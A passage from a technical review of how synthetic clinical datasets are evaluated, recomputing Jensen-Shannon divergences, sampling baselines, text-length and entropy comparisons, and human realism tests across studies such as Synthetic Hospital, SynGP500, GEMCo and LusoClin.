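Each chapter makes its own contribution to the JSD, and the published shares are enough to calculate it. Circulatory diseases make up 12.6% of diagnoses in Synthetic Hospital and 1.4% in Synthea, an average of 7.0%. Their contribution is

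½ × 0.126 × log₂(0.126/0.070) + ½ × 0.014 × log₂(0.014/0.070) ≈ 0.0534 − 0.0163 ≈ 0.037 bits

The same calculation for all 21 chapters gives the following.

| ICD-10 chapter | Synthetic Hospital | Synthea | Average | Contribution (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health status and contacts (Z00–Z99) | 9.3% | 56.8% | 33.05% | 0.1368 |
| Circulatory | 12.6% | 1.4% | 7.0% | 0.0372 |
| Endocrine and metabolic | 13.8% | 3.1% | 8.45% | 0.0264 |
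| Infectious | 5.5% | 0.1% | 2.8% | 0.0244 |
| Neoplasms | 5.0% | 0.3% | 2.65% | 0.0182 |
| Digestive | 5.2% | 9.9% | 7.55% | 0.0054 |
| Mental and behavioural | 6.0% | 9.4% | 7.7% | 0.0027 |
| Other 14 chapters together | 42.3% | 19.1% | | 0.0740 |
| Total | 99.7% | 100.1% | | 0.3251 |

The total of 0.325 agrees with the published 0.326, given that the shares are rounded to a tenth of a percent.

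One chapter, Z00–Z99, accounts for 0.137, or 42%, of the total. Its contribution may reflect record-keeping more than disease. The Synthea figures count record entries, about 35 per patient, so a routine entry repeated at every check-up counts each time. Counting each patient once per condition could give quite different shares.

Leaving out the Z00–Z99 chapter and rescaling the rest to 100% lowers the JSD only to about 0.22. The main reason is that digestive, mental and respiratory conditions make up 63% of what remains in Synthea, compared with 17% in Synthetic Hospital. These three chapters contributed 0.012 to the original JSD and 0.10 to the new one. The Z00–Z99 entries had therefore hidden part of the remaining gap by shrinking every other chapter's share.

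The rank correlation of 0.70 makes the match seem much closer than the JSD of 0.326 does, because it depends only on the order of the chapters. Z00–Z99 ranks first in Synthea and third in Synthetic Hospital, so its rank is similar in both even though its share is very different.

### One comparison, four possible scores

As with the age groups, the score depends on the unit. For this comparison, the divergence is 0.325 in bits or 0.225 in nats, and the corresponding distances are 0.57 and 0.47. *Synthetic Hospital* does not state the unit beside its results, and only the recomputation shows that they are divergences in bits.

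Common software makes mix-ups likely. The `jensenshannon` function in SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing, returns the distance and uses natural logarithms by default. For these data it would return 0.47. An R function called `jsd` also uses natural logarithms by default, but it returns the divergence, and it lists each category's contribution separately unless the user requests the sum, which here would be 0.225. Two teams could use the default settings on identical data and publish figures that differ by a factor of two.

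### What code mapping and broad chapters hide

Comparing diagnoses requires both datasets to use the same coding system, and each translation adds errors. For Synthetic Hospital, Kimi 2.5 suggested an ICD-10 code for each diagnosis, and a program accepted the code if it was in the official table and specific enough for billing. The program accepted codes for 83.2% of the 53,746 diagnoses that the model had extracted. Another 5.0% ended up with no code, and 7.3% kept a code that failed the check.

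Checking that a code exists does not show that it is the right one. The man with the perforated appendix has the code K35.890, which in the American version of ICD-10 means acute appendicitis *without* perforation. This error does not affect the comparison by chapter, because both forms of appendicitis are digestive diseases. A code from the wrong chapter would change the result, and that mistake is easy to make because ICD-10 does not sort purely by organ. Lung cancer, for example, is classed with the neoplasms, not the respiratory diseases.

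Synthea uses another system, SNOMED CT. Park and colleagues translated its entries with their existing tables and 50 extra rules based on organ systems, which together covered 94.1% of the entries. The untranslated 5.9% cannot explain the gap, because the JSD would still be about 0.25 even if all of them belonged to the chapters that would bring the two datasets closest together. Errors among the translated entries are harder to bound.

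Chapters are also very broad. The circulatory chapter contains both high blood pressure and heart attacks, so a generator could replace every case of one with the other without changing the chapter's share. Two datasets could even have identical chapter shares but no specific codes in common, which would give a JSD of 0 by chapter and 1 by code. Finer categories cannot lower the JSD, so the code-level figure must be at least the chapter figure of 0.326.

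Two groups of patients can match closely by ICD-10 chapter and still differ in their specific diagnoses. *Synthetic Hospital* divides its patients into 800 for training and 268 held out for testing, balanced by their main ICD-10 chapter. The chapter shares agree to within one percentage point, yet 46% of the diagnoses among the held-out patients never occur among the training patients. The researchers welcome this difference because it lets them test models on unfamiliar diseases.

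### How much divergence chance alone produces

Finer categories have a cost, because they raise the sampling baseline, the JSD that chance alone produces between two random samples of the same data. This baseline is simple to estimate. When P and Q are close, the JSD is approximately

JSD ≈ ⅛ × sum over all categories i of (P(i) − Q(i))² / M(i) nats

where M is again the average of the two. Now suppose that both datasets are random samples from one population, with n diagnoses in the first and m in the second, and that category i has a true share of p(i). The average squared gap between the two observed shares is

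p(i) × (1 − p(i)) × (1/n + 1/m)

M(i) is close to p(i), so dividing by it leaves (1 − p(i)) × (1/n + 1/m). Over k categories, the terms 1 − p(i) add up to k − 1, because the shares add up to 1. The expected JSD is therefore

(k − 1) × (1/n + 1/m) / 8 nats, or (k − 1) × (1/n + 1/m) / (8 ln 2) bits

For 21 chapters and two samples of 500 diagnoses each, this is about 0.014 bits. With 5,000 diagnoses in each sample, it is about 0.0014 bits. The average does not depend on which chapters are common, because the shares cancel out.

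Karasan and Hekimoğlu (2026), in *Statistical Properties and Power Analysis of Divergence Measures*, studied how banks monitor credit-risk models and derived the distribution of JSD values that arise by chance. For two samples of sizes n and m drawn from the same distribution over k categories, the JSD in nats is approximately ⅛ × (1/n + 1/m) times a chi-square variable with k − 1 degrees of freedom. In the example with 500 diagnoses, about one pair of samples in twenty would exceed 0.023 bits. Their simulation with ten categories supports the formula, although the paper gives the sample size as 500 and the simulation's average of 0.0023 nats matches the formula's prediction for samples of 1,000.

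Chance does not explain the results for Synthetic Hospital. Even if each patient counted as only one diagnosis, the baseline would be about 0.003 bits for both comparisons. The measured values, 0.029 and 0.326 bits, are nearly ten times and about a hundred times as large. For the comparison with the source questions, even 0.003 is too high a baseline, because the patients reuse 80% of those questions and datasets that share material should differ less than independent samples.

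The approximation fails when some categories are nearly empty. Karasan and Hekimoğlu recommend at least five expected cases in every category and at least 400 cases in each sample. In a sample of 500 with Synthetic Hospital's shares, the chapters for eye diseases, ear diseases and external causes would each have fewer than five expected cases. A researcher can merge small categories or use a permutation test. The test pools the two datasets, splits the pool at random into groups of the original sizes thousands of times, and recomputes the JSD for each split to show which values chance produces. *Bootstrap Methods for the Empirical Study of Decision-Making and Information Flows* (2013) describes a related method that resamples the data to estimate how much a small sample inflates the JSD and correct for it.

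The formula also assumes that diagnoses are independent, but one patient's diagnoses are often correlated. Thousands of entries from a few hundred patients therefore contain less information than the same number from as many different patients, and the true baseline is higher than the formula gives. For the same reason, a permutation test must shuffle whole patients.

Steigerwald, Rudolph and colleagues (2026) took this approach in *GEMCo*, a set of 86 German email counselling conversations written so that researchers could share them in place of confidential ones. Counsellors invented some of the conversations and wrote the others with trained students who played the clients. The team compared them with 124 real conversations, using classifiers to label what the counsellors did and what the clients felt. For the baseline, they split the real conversations into random halves 1,000 times and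 calculated the JSD between the halves.

| Labels | Categories | GEMCo and real | Two halves of the real data, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counsellor's actions | 9 | 0.0035 | 0.0016 |
| Counsellor's actions | 38 | 0.0086 | 0.0051 |
| Client's emotions | 7 | 0.0036 | 0.0013 |
| Client's emotions | 28 | 0.0087 | 0.0057 |

With finer emotion labels, the JSD more than doubles but the baseline more than quadruples, so the gap is closer to what chance produces. A reader who saw only the third column might wrongly conclude that the finer labels had revealed a worse mismatch.

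Sample size also matters. Each half of the real data holds only 62 conversations, fewer than either dataset in the actual comparison, which makes chance differences between the halves larger than they would be at the actual sample sizes. For the nine counsellor actions, GEMCo's 0.0035 was higher than the values from 96% of the splits, a borderline result. When Steigerwald and colleagues resampled the real data in groups of 86 and 124, 95% of the chance values were below 0.0020, well under GEMCo's value. GEMCo's difference from the real conversations is still small compared with that of two English counselling datasets, which were at least ten times as far from them when the team labelled all the datasets in the same way.

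### Could physicians tell the records from real ones?

Park and colleagues also tested whether individual records look real. Ten licensed physicians each read the same ten patient charts, five from Synthetic Hospital and five from MIMIC-IV, and marked each as real or synthetic. They were right in 53 of 100 judgments (95% confidence interval 43% to 63%), compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The physicians agreed with one another no more often than chance would predict, so they probably shared no reliable clue.

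The test is too small to show that the records are indistinguishable. If physicians' true accuracy were 60%, a test of 100 independent judgments would fail to detect that ability more than half the time. The judgments also cover only ten charts, so five unusually convincing synthetic patients could have decided the result.

Before the physicians read the real charts, the researchers also rearranged them into Synthetic Hospital's format, spelled out some abbreviations, reduced long radiology reports to their conclusions and removed sections that only one of the two sources could have. This was sensible, because the physicians could otherwise have recognized MIMIC by its layout. But as a result, the test provides little evidence about whether the synthetic records look like real ones as hospitals store them.

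It is also unclear how physicians decide whether a record is real. In a similar test of Patient-Zero's records, Lai and colleagues found that senior physicians judged 75% of the real records and 60.7% of the synthetic ones to be human-written. The physicians tended to attribute complete, orderly records to people and incomplete or disorganized ones to AI, although real records have many gaps and are often disorganized. A generator can therefore do well on such a test by matching physicians' idea of a good record. Synthetic Hospital does not deliberately simulate missing data, contradictions or documentation errors, so a model that does well on it may still perform poorly on ordinary records.

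Even a perfect result would leave the disease mix untested. A thousand convincing charts of the same rare disease would each pass.

### Diseases that occur together

Chapter shares don't show which conditions occur together in the same patient, so Park and colleagues also tested combinations. They chose ten pairs of conditions that doctors expect to find together and calculated an odds ratio for each. For diabetes and chronic kidney disease, the odds ratio is the odds of kidney disease among patients with diabetes divided by the odds among patients without diabetes. A value of 1 means no association.

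All ten ratios were above 4. The ratio was 14.3 for diabetes and chronic kidney disease, 16.0 for atrial fibrillation and stroke, 9.4 for high blood pressure and heart failure, and 100.2 for alcoholic liver disease and varices (swollen veins that can bleed).

The associations point in the right direction, but the paper gives no odds ratios from real records for comparison, so they could be several times too strong. There is reason to suspect this, because exam writers mention related conditions as clues, and the program that built the patients joined questions based on a shared diagnosis. If one question mentions diabetes and kidney injury, and another mentions kidney injury and heart failure, joining them creates a patient with both diabetes and heart failure, a combination that neither question contains.

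Patients with more visits also collect more diagnoses of every kind, which makes unrelated diseases seem linked. Suppose two unrelated diseases each affect 5% of patients with short records and 20% of patients with long ones, and half the patients have long records. Across all patients, the odds ratio is about 1.5, well short of 4, so this effect cannot account for the results by itself. Pairs of diseases with no medical connection would have been a useful control, because any strong association between them would have to come from the way the patients were built.

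### When a test set can differ from the population

Synthetic Hospital differs from Synthea by design. Park and colleagues want plausible, coherent records that test whether a model can diagnose. Teaching material is full of such cases. A faithful sample of everyday care would fill much of the test with routine visits.

This is a good reason for a benchmark, and medical exams are built on the same principle. It works as long as nobody treats the overall score as a forecast of clinical performance. A model that handles 95% of Z00–Z99 entries correctly and 60% of everything else would score 63% with Synthetic Hospital's shares and 80% with Synthea's. Publishing the results for each chapter would solve much of the problem, since a hospital could then weight them by its own mix of patients.

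Reweighting works only if the test set has enough cases of every condition the hospital treats. It can correct for a chapter with four times too many cases, but not for a missing chapter. Synthetic Hospital has at least a few cases in all 21 chapters, while Synthea's shares for perinatal conditions, eye diseases and external causes all round to 0.0%. Synthetic Hospital therefore has better coverage as a test set. The JSD between the two doesn't reflect this advantage because it is symmetric, so it is 0.326 whichever one is the reference.

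A high divergence is a problem when the result depends on how common a disease is. For example, an alarm might detect 90% of cases of a disease and wrongly flag 10% of other patients. If 12.6% of patients have the disease, 56% of its alerts are correct, but if only 1.4% have it, 11% are correct. A developer who tested the alarm on data with too many cases would badly overestimate how often its alerts are correct.

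Park and colleagues warn that their dataset cannot replace population-based records for training models or for epidemiology, but they also release 800 of its patients, with answers, as a training set. A model trained on them could learn to find evidence in a chart, but it could also learn to expect diseases as often as they appear in exams.

### SynGP500: categories matched to national statistics

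In *SynGP500*, Songsiritat (2025), an Australian general practitioner, took the opposite approach and used GPT-5 to write 500 notes of visits by adults. Songsiritat based the choice of cases on the national training curriculum for general practitioners, weighted by statistics from BEACH, a long-running study of what Australian general practitioners see and do.

Afterwards, a language model sorted the notes into 28 BEACH categories, and Songsiritat checked a tenth of its decisions. Most categories were within one or two percentage points of the national figures, which the paper describes as strong alignment. But many categories are so small that a difference of one point is proportionally large. Skin symptoms other than rashes account for 1.1% in BEACH and 3.4% in SynGP500, and swelling accounts for 0.7% in BEACH and 1.8% in SynGP500. Depression is twice as common in SynGP500 as in BEACH.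 The largest gap is in "Other", which accounts for 40.4% in BEACH and 28.1% in SynGP500. Songsiritat attributes this gap to the emphasis on curriculum topics.

The paper does not report a JSD, but its table allows one to be calculated. The columns add up to 97.7% and 96.3%, and after rescaling both to 100%, the JSD is about 0.029 bits. If the national figures are treated as exact, a random sample of 500 notes from real visits would have a JSD of about 0.010 bits by chance alone. The match is therefore good, but not as close as a random sample would be. This baseline is rough because several categories have fewer than five expected notes.

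The JSD between Synthetic Hospital and its exam questions is also 0.029, by coincidence. The two values are not comparable, because one uses 28 reasons for seeing a doctor and the other uses 21 disease chapters. Both measure the difference between a dataset and the figures or material that shaped it.

BEACH is an imperfect reference for SynGP500 because it covers patients of all ages, while SynGP500 has no children. Matching BEACH's shares of earache, fever and vaccination exactly would give SynGP500's adults some of the children's reasons for seeing a doctor. Figures for adults alone would have been a better target.

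Songsiritat had no ethics approval to use real notes, so the evidence of usefulness is indirect. Training MedCAT, a program that finds medical terms in text, on SynGP500 raised its F1 score, which accounts for both missed terms and false finds, from 0.61 to 0.70. The test used 19 fictional notes that Songsiritat wrote and labelled. The improvement suggests that SynGP500 contains useful medical language, but we can't attribute it to the match with BEACH, because Songsiritat did not train MedCAT on a version of SynGP500 with a different mix of cases.

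## Text length and wording: clinical notes written by language models

Counting diagnoses shows what a set of notes is about, but not how the notes are written. Two notes can carry the same diagnosis code even if one is a page of abbreviations and the other a short essay. Researchers who generate notes therefore also compare the length and vocabulary of synthetic notes with those of real ones. A program can measure both in seconds, but it uses no medical knowledge, so the results are weak evidence that a note makes medical sense.

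### Thirteen real physiotherapy records and twenty synthetic ones

For *Privacy-, linguistic-, and information-preserving synthesis of clinical documentation through generative agents* (2025), van Velzen, van der Willigen and colleagues started from the records of 13 patients with low back pain at one Dutch clinic. They removed the patients' identifying details and gave the clinicians invented names. They produced 20 new records with two "generative agents", which are language models with assigned roles. The supervisor agent, prompted to act as an experienced physiotherapist, handed out the work and checked it. The worker agent wrote the records, using the real ones as examples of style. Each new record had a history, a diagnosis, goals, a treatment plan and three to eight progress notes.

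| Measure | Real records | Synthetic records |
|---|---|---|
| Number of records | 13 | 20 |
| Average length in characters | 13,370 | 9,412 |
| Entropy per character, all records pooled | 4.86 bits | 4.69 bits |
| Entropy per word, all records pooled | 9.35 bits | 9.98 bits |

The synthetic records were about 30% shorter than the real ones. Van Velzen and colleagues suspect that the synthetic records leave out clinical detail, but also note that real records often contain repetition and that the number of different words per record was similar. A character count can't show whether the synthetic records lack information or just repeat less. Replacing names during preparation had also made the real records slightly longer by adding words and labels.

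### How to compute a JSD for text length

A JSD for text length requires the length of every note, not just the average, and the result depends on two choices.

Measuring length in characters, words or tokens (the word fragments that language models process) can give different results for the same notes. For example, "SOB", a common abbreviation for shortness of breath, is one word and three characters long, while the full phrase is three words and 19 characters, including spaces. A generator that expands abbreviations therefore adds proportionally more characters than words. Token counts also vary between language models, because each model family splits words in its own way.

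The other choice is where to divide the scale into bins. Suppose there are 100 real and 100 synthetic notes, each up to 20,000 characters long. If the scale is divided into four ranges of 5,000 characters, the ranges contain, from shortest to longest, 10%, 20%, 40% and 30% of the real notes and 10%, 50%, 30% and 10% of the synthetic ones. Within each range, the lengths are evenly spread.

| Bin width in characters | Number of bins | JSD between real and synthetic | JSD expected from chance alone |
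|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 0.067 | 0.004 |
| 5,000 | 4 | 0.091 | 0.011 |
| 1 | 20,000 | Over 0.99 | Over 0.99 |

If all the notes fall in a single bin, the JSD is 0 however much their lengths differ. If the bins are one character wide, hardly any two notes share a bin, so the JSD is close to 1, even between two random samples of real notes. A published JSD for length therefore means little without the bin edges and the JSD between two such samples.

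Very long notes also make equal-width bins less useful for comparing lengths. Schiezaro, Rosa and colleagues (2026) assembled Brazilian hospital records in *Guardians of the data*. The longest real training record has 4,022 words, and the longest synthetic one has 637. Twenty equal-width bins over the full range would each be about 200 words wide, and every synthetic record would fall into the first four. Bins that each hold a tenth of the real notes would show more detail where most notes lie.

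*A Multifaceted benchmarking of synthetic electronic health record generation models* measures record size by counting the distinct medical concepts in each record. It divides the possible range of counts into 20 equal bins and adds up the differences between the real and synthetic histograms. The paper includes this test because a generator can get each concept's frequency right and still put the wrong number of concepts in each record.

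The Wasserstein distance needs no bins and is measured in characters, which most people will find easier to judge than a JSD. It is never smaller than the difference between the average lengths, so for the physiotherapy records it is at least 3,958 characters.

It would also help if dataset papers reported the JSD for age, text length and diagnosis together, against the same reference dataset. *SynEHR* (2026) partly does this. It reports JSDs for visit length and diagnosis codes, but in coded hospital records, which contain no notes. In one of its two sets of results, the JSD for visit length ranges from 0.017 to 0.662 depending on the generator.

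### What a word-frequency JSD of 0.377 means

Researchers compare wording by treating each word as a category. Van Velzen and colleagues combined the real records into one text and the synthetic records into another, calculated each word's share of each text, and obtained a JSD of 0.377. They describe this as a moderate divergence in their results table, but they label a related measure "Jensen-Shannon distance" in one of their figures. If 0.377 is also a distance, the divergence is its square, which is only 0.14.

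The JSD depends on the amount of text, because a small text contains many words that occur only once or twice. Suppose someone splits a text in two by randomly assigning each occurrence of a word to one of the halves. A word that occurs once appears in only one half, so it adds its whole share of the text to the JSD. A word that occurs twice has an even chance of landing in the same half both times, so on average it adds half its share. A word that occurs three times adds about 31% of its share on average. If words used once make up 5% of the text and words used twice make up 4%, these words alone produce a JSD of 0.07 between the two halves. In a larger text, rare words make up a smaller share, so the JSD between the halves is lower.

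The physiotherapy texts are small, with about 174,000 characters in the real records and 188,000 in the synthetic ones. Words also cluster by patient, as diagnoses do, which raises the baseline further. The physiotherapy study has no baseline like the one Steigerwald and colleagues calculated, so we can't tell how much of the 0.377 is due to chance.

Document length also affects comparisons of individual records. When van Velzen and colleagues compared each record with all 33 pooled, the JSD averaged 0.230 for the real records and 0.262 for the synthetic ones. They take this as a sign that the synthetic records vary more. But a shorter record has room for fewer of the pool's words, so it would differ more from the pool even if its author used the same vocabulary. Cutting every record to the same number of words first would remove this effect.

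Part of the divergence comes from abbreviations. The real records contain many, while the worker agent was instructed to expand them. "LBP" and "low back pain" mean the same thing but have no words in common, so the JSD treats them as unrelated.

### Entropy and the classifier

Entropy measures how unpredictable a text is, one word or character at a time. If p(i) is the share of word i in the text, the entropy per word is

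H = −(sum over all words i of p(i) × log₂ p(i))

The synthetic records have more varied wording than the real ones. Their 9.98 bits per word correspond to a random choice among about 1,010 equally common words, compared with 9.35 bits, or about 650 words, for the real records. The synthetic text is less varied in its characters, with the equivalent of 26 equally common characters compared with 29 in the real text.

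The difference also holds for individual records. In all 260 possible pairs of one real and one synthetic record, the synthetic record had higher word entropy and lower character entropy than the real one. Length can't explain the difference in word entropy. Longer texts usually have higher word entropy because they have room for more different words, but the real records were longer and had lower word entropy. Repetition in the real records is a more likely cause.

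The researchers also trained a classifier to tell synthetic records from real ones. Its AUC was 1.0, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Length was one of the main clues, and van Velzen and colleagues suggest that matching the lengths would make the synthetic records much harder to detect. That seems optimistic, because word entropy alone separates all 33 records.

Synthetic notes can match real ones in length and entropy, with a low JSD between them, and still contain clinical errors. For example, swapping "left" and "right" throughout a set of notes makes every mention of a side wrong but leaves the average number of words and the entropy per word unchanged. If the two words are equally common, the word-frequency JSD between the original and altered notes is exactly 0.

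All 20 synthetic patients were women, which may be the most obvious fault in the records, but none of the study's ten measures tests for it. The researchers noticed this themselves, and also noticed that the treatment plans were much the same for every patient. They did not train a medical model on the records, so the study offers no evidence on whether a JSD of 0.377 is low enough for the records to be useful.

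### 4.6 million notes rephrased by three language models

Liu, Soni and Nguyen (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs*, compared resemblance and usefulness on the same notes. They had three small open models rewrite 4.6 million notes from MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV, about 1.4 billion words, in "high-quality" clinical English. The models were Llama 3.1, Mistral 0.3 and Qwen 2.5, each with seven or eight billion parameters. Each model rewrote the notes twice, once whole and once in chunks of about 150 words.

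The rewritten notes still describe real patients, so they are not synthetic records in the strict sense. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that rephrasing gives up the privacy protection that usually motivates synthetic data. Rephrasing helps evaluation, however, because evaluators can check every rewritten note against its original.

In a sample of 6,000 notes, the rewritten versions were shorter but had longer sentences and scored as harder to read. The researchers used software to find medical concepts in both versions. The rewritten notes often lost concepts for medical devices and for spaces and junctions in the body, and gained more general concepts, such as natural processes and clinical attributes. Genes also ranked high among the lost concepts, which is odd for hospital notes. The software may have mistaken clinical abbreviations for gene names and counted them as lost when the models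 spelled them out.

To test usefulness, the researchers trained prediction models on each version of the notes and tested them on the same version, using outcomes from the patients' real files. The real outcomes make this test stronger than most that train and test on synthetic data, because they are harder to predict from rewritten notes that omit relevant facts. The test doesn't show how a model trained only on rewritten notes would perform on original ones.

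| Version of the notes | Average words per note | Death in hospital (AUC) | Readmission within 30 days (AUC) | ICD-10 coding (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | About 300 | 0.873 | 0.627 | 0.564 |
| Llama, whole notes | 260 | 0.874 | 0.602 | 0.458 |
| Mistral, whole notes | 289 | 0.879 | 0.637 | 0.522 |
| Qwen, whole notes | 263 | 0.861 | 0.564 | 0.452 |
| Llama, chunks | 482 | 0.874 | 0.654 | 0.539 |
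| Mistral, chunks | 376 | 0.881 | 0.643 | 0.549 |
| Qwen, chunks | 315 | 0.868 | 0.618 | 0.519 |

Rewriting made almost no difference for deaths. The paper reaches the same conclusion for readmissions because the confidence intervals overlap, but those intervals are wide. Qwen scored 0.564 with whole notes, halfway between the result for the original notes and guessing, so a real loss is possible.

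ICD-10 coding is harder because the model must choose from nearly 8,000 codes and a single phrase can determine the right one. Rewriting whole notes lowered the F1 score by 4 to 11 percentage points, while rewriting them in chunks lowered it by 1.5 to 4.5 points.

Average length is a poor guide to these scores. Llama's chunked notes were about 60% longer than the originals, the worst match in the table, yet they ranked second of the six rewritten versions on the coding test. Mistral's whole notes and Qwen's chunked notes were both within about 5% of the original length and ranked third and fourth. The comparison is rough because the averages cover all types of note, while the coding test used only discharge summaries.

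### Did the similarity scores track usefulness?

Liu and colleagues tested this more directly by changing the instructions. They asked for minimal changes, rearranged sentences, formal clinical language, simpler English or a substantial revision. The similarity between the rewritten and original notes varied greatly with the instruction. The default request for "high-quality" English altered the text about as much as the request for a substantial revision. Scores on the broad prediction tasks hardly changed, so similarity of wording did not show how useful the notes were for those tasks.

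How many facts survived was a better guide to the coding results. The researchers had Google's Gemini models break 25 notes and their rewritten versions into more than 10,000 single facts and check each one. Precision is the share of facts in the rewritten note that the original supports. Recall is the share of facts in the original that survive in the rewritten note. For the five discharge summaries of more than 2,000 words, the results were:

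| Version | Precision | Recall | Average number of facts in the rewritten note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, whole notes | 0.904 | 0.309 | 101 |
| Llama, chunks | 0.868 | 0.794 | 297 |
| Mistral, whole notes | 0.959 | 0.719 | 186 |
| Mistral, chunks | 0.938 | 0.779 | 251 |

Working in chunks raised recall and the coding score for both models, and Llama gained more on each measure. Five notes and two models are too few to establish a rule, but a link between the two measures makes sense because a model can't code a condition that the note no longer mentions.

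However, chunking lowered precision. Llama's whole-note versions had roughly ten facts per long note that the original didn't support, while the chunked versions had about 39, partly because they contain nearly three times as many facts. A model given only one chunk may also fill in details without the information in the others. A team that needs training text for coding might accept this, but a teacher who wants reliable example cases probably would not.

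A comparison of lengths or word frequencies would miss many of the errors. One rewritten note gave a respiration rate of 142 breaths a minute, but 142 was the patient's blood pressure. Another described a tobacco user as a non-smoker. Others contained invented names for patients whose real names had been removed from MIMIC.

The rewritten notes were useful as extra training material. Adding Mistral's chunked versions to the original training notes raised the coding score on original test notes only slightly, from 0.564 to 0.570. For 391 rare codes, the score nearly tripled, from 0.036 to 0.104, but was still poor. Liu and colleagues also found no significant change in fairness between groups defined by age, sex or ethnicity when they predicted deaths and readmissions. This is reassuring about rephrasing but is weak evidence about generators that invent patients, because rephrasing keeps the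 original mix of people.

### When a difference in length matters

A large difference in length can be harmless if the task depends only on short passages. Schiezaro and colleagues wanted to train software to find names, dates and other identifying details in Brazilian hospital records so that hospitals could remove them. Their real training records averaged 650 words, while the synthetic ones, which GPT-4o wrote from 50 altered real examples, averaged 254.

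The researchers trained one copy of the language model mBERT on the real records and another on the synthetic ones, then tested both on 201 real records. The copy trained on synthetic records had an F1 score of 0.892, compared with 0.880 for the one trained on real records. The difference is small, but training on the much shorter synthetic records did not lower the score.

This is partly because each training set held roughly 25,000 labelled details, which were examples of what the software had to find. The synthetic records had fewer each, about 22 compared with 28 in the real ones, but there were more synthetic records. Recognizing a name usually takes only a few words of context, so most of the extra text in the real records would have added little. mBERT can also process only 512 tokens at a time, so it could not have processed many of the real records whole.

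The mix of labelled details also differed, with dates making up 46% of them in the real training records but only 10% in the synthetic ones. A JSD on these categories would have indicated a poor match, yet the model trained on synthetic records found most dates, probably because dates follow a few regular patterns.

Length matters much more for a model that must read a long chart and combine facts from different parts of it. In the fact-checking by Liu and colleagues, Llama's whole-note versions kept 59% of the facts across all 25 notes but only 31% in the five longest. Testing the same model only on 250-word notes would not reveal this weakness. A model that reads real charts also has to recognize old text that staff have copied forward, which it can't learn to do from synthetic charts that contain no copied text.

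A note may also be short because of a technical limit. Falis, Gema and colleagues (2024), in *Can GPT-3.5 generate and code discharge summaries?*, had GPT-3.5 write 9,606 discharge summaries from lists of diagnoses and procedures. Although the number of codes per summary was similar, the summaries were generally shorter than those in MIMIC-IV, possibly because GPT-3.5 could handle only 4,096 tokens for the prompt and answer together. Newer models can write far more at once.

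Four clinicians judged that the short summaries stated the requested conditions correctly but lacked variety, supporting information and a believable story. Adding the summaries to the real training data still improved coding models' accuracy on the rare codes that Falis and colleagues had targeted, though it slightly lowered overall accuracy.

### LusoClin: notes written to a set length

Synthetic notes sometimes match real ones in length because researchers specify the length in the prompt. In *LusoClin*, Lopes and Félix (2026) created 54,518 synthetic notes in European Portuguese with a small Llama model they had further trained on real notes. Their main reference dataset was SemClinBr, a set of 1,000 real Brazilian notes. They prompted the model for 10 sentences and 130 words, limits they took from the average size of the SemClinBr notes.

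The synthetic notes were slightly longer than the real ones and had similar numbers of sentences, but the real notes varied more in length. The similar averages mainly show that the model roughly followed its instructions. The synthetic notes' smaller variation is more informative, because real staff write two lines about one patient and a page about another.

Lopes and Félix also used software to label eight types of medical information in both datasets. Each type's share of the labelled items differed by 3.7 percentage points on average, which they describe as close alignment. The published shares give a JSD of about 0.019 bits and a total variation distance of 0.15, so 15% of the labelled items in one dataset would have to change type to match the other. Diagnoses account for 24% of the items in the synthetic LusoClin notes and 16% in SemClinBr. Test results, vital signs and dosages together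 account for 31% in LusoClin and 45% in SemClinBr, so the synthetic notes give proportionally fewer of the measurements that a doctor would need to check a diagnosis.

### Why readers judged two-thirds of the real notes synthetic

Human readers can notice medical errors that counts miss, so Lopes and Félix asked medical professionals and students to judge whether notes were real or synthetic. The readers judged four of the six real notes (67%) synthetic, but with so few notes, the 95% confidence interval runs from 22% to 96%.

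The sample of real notes shrank to six because Lopes and Félix dropped the 30 notes on which the two readers disagreed. They had collected 149 judgments on 78 notes, with two judgments each for 71 of them. The readers agreed no more often than chance would predict, with a Cohen's kappa of −0.04, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Readers called four of the six remaining real notes synthetic, and 32 of the 35 remaining LusoClin notes (91%).

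Keeping only the agreements exaggerates whichever answer is more common. The published table makes it possible to count every vote on the 71 notes:

| Notes | Votes for "synthetic" | Share of all votes | Share expected among agreeing pairs if readers vote independently | Share reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real (SemClinBr) | 16 of 28 | 57% | 64% | 67% |
| Synthetic (LusoClin) | 86 of 114 | 75% | 90% | 91% |

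The reported shares are almost exactly what we would expect if the readers voted independently. The full votes suggest that the readers were suspicious of all the notes, and only somewhat more suspicious of the synthetic ones. With just 28 votes on real notes, the gap between 57% and 75% could be due to chance.

Dialect may have added to the suspicion, because the readers came from the University of Porto and the real notes were Brazilian. Readers explained only twice why they called a real note synthetic, and one explanation was Brazilian wording. They also judged an earlier version of LusoClin. Lopes and Félix later replaced many Brazilian expressions, corrected missing accents and removed the notes that a classifier did not label as European Portuguese, nearly half the collection.

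This kind of test needs real notes for comparison. Without them, the 75% would look like proof that LusoClin is unconvincing. The physicians' 53% on *Synthetic Hospital*'s charts is also ambiguous, because physicians who guessed would score about the same whatever the quality of the records.

Readers may also prefer writing that is less like real notes. In a blinded review of Patient-Zero's records, Lai and colleagues asked senior physicians to rate language quality on a five-point scale. Ten synthetic records averaged 2.4 and ten real ones 1.8, though the difference is uncertain with so few records. Lopes and Félix found a similar pattern with perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts the next word. On one Portuguese model, LusoClin's synthetic notes scored 68 and the real notes 83. Lopes and Félix count the lower score in LusoClin's favour because other studies have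 linked low perplexity to coherent medical text. But it also means the synthetic notes are more predictable than the real ones, so they don't match real notes on this measure.

The readers' comments are more useful than their verdicts. They gave 41 reasons for calling a LusoClin note synthetic. They cited medical errors seven times, missing key information six times and notes that made no sense five times. Another seven times, they said only that the note felt synthetic.

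## Coded hospital stays: comparing generators trained on the MIMIC records

Besides writing notes, hospital staff summarize each stay in standard codes, partly for billing. A stay for pneumonia might become a dozen diagnosis codes, a few procedure codes, and lists of drugs and laboratory tests. Many generators trained on MIMIC produce only these codes and lists, without any text.

### How a stay becomes a row of zeros and ones

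*Multi-Label Clinical Time-Series Generation via Conditional GAN* (Lu, Reddy and colleagues, 2022) uses a common format in which each stay is a row of 4,880 digits, one for every diagnosis code in the paper's part of MIMIC-III. A digit is 1 if the patient received that diagnosis and 0 if not. The average stay has 13 ones. A patient with several stays becomes a sequence of rows.

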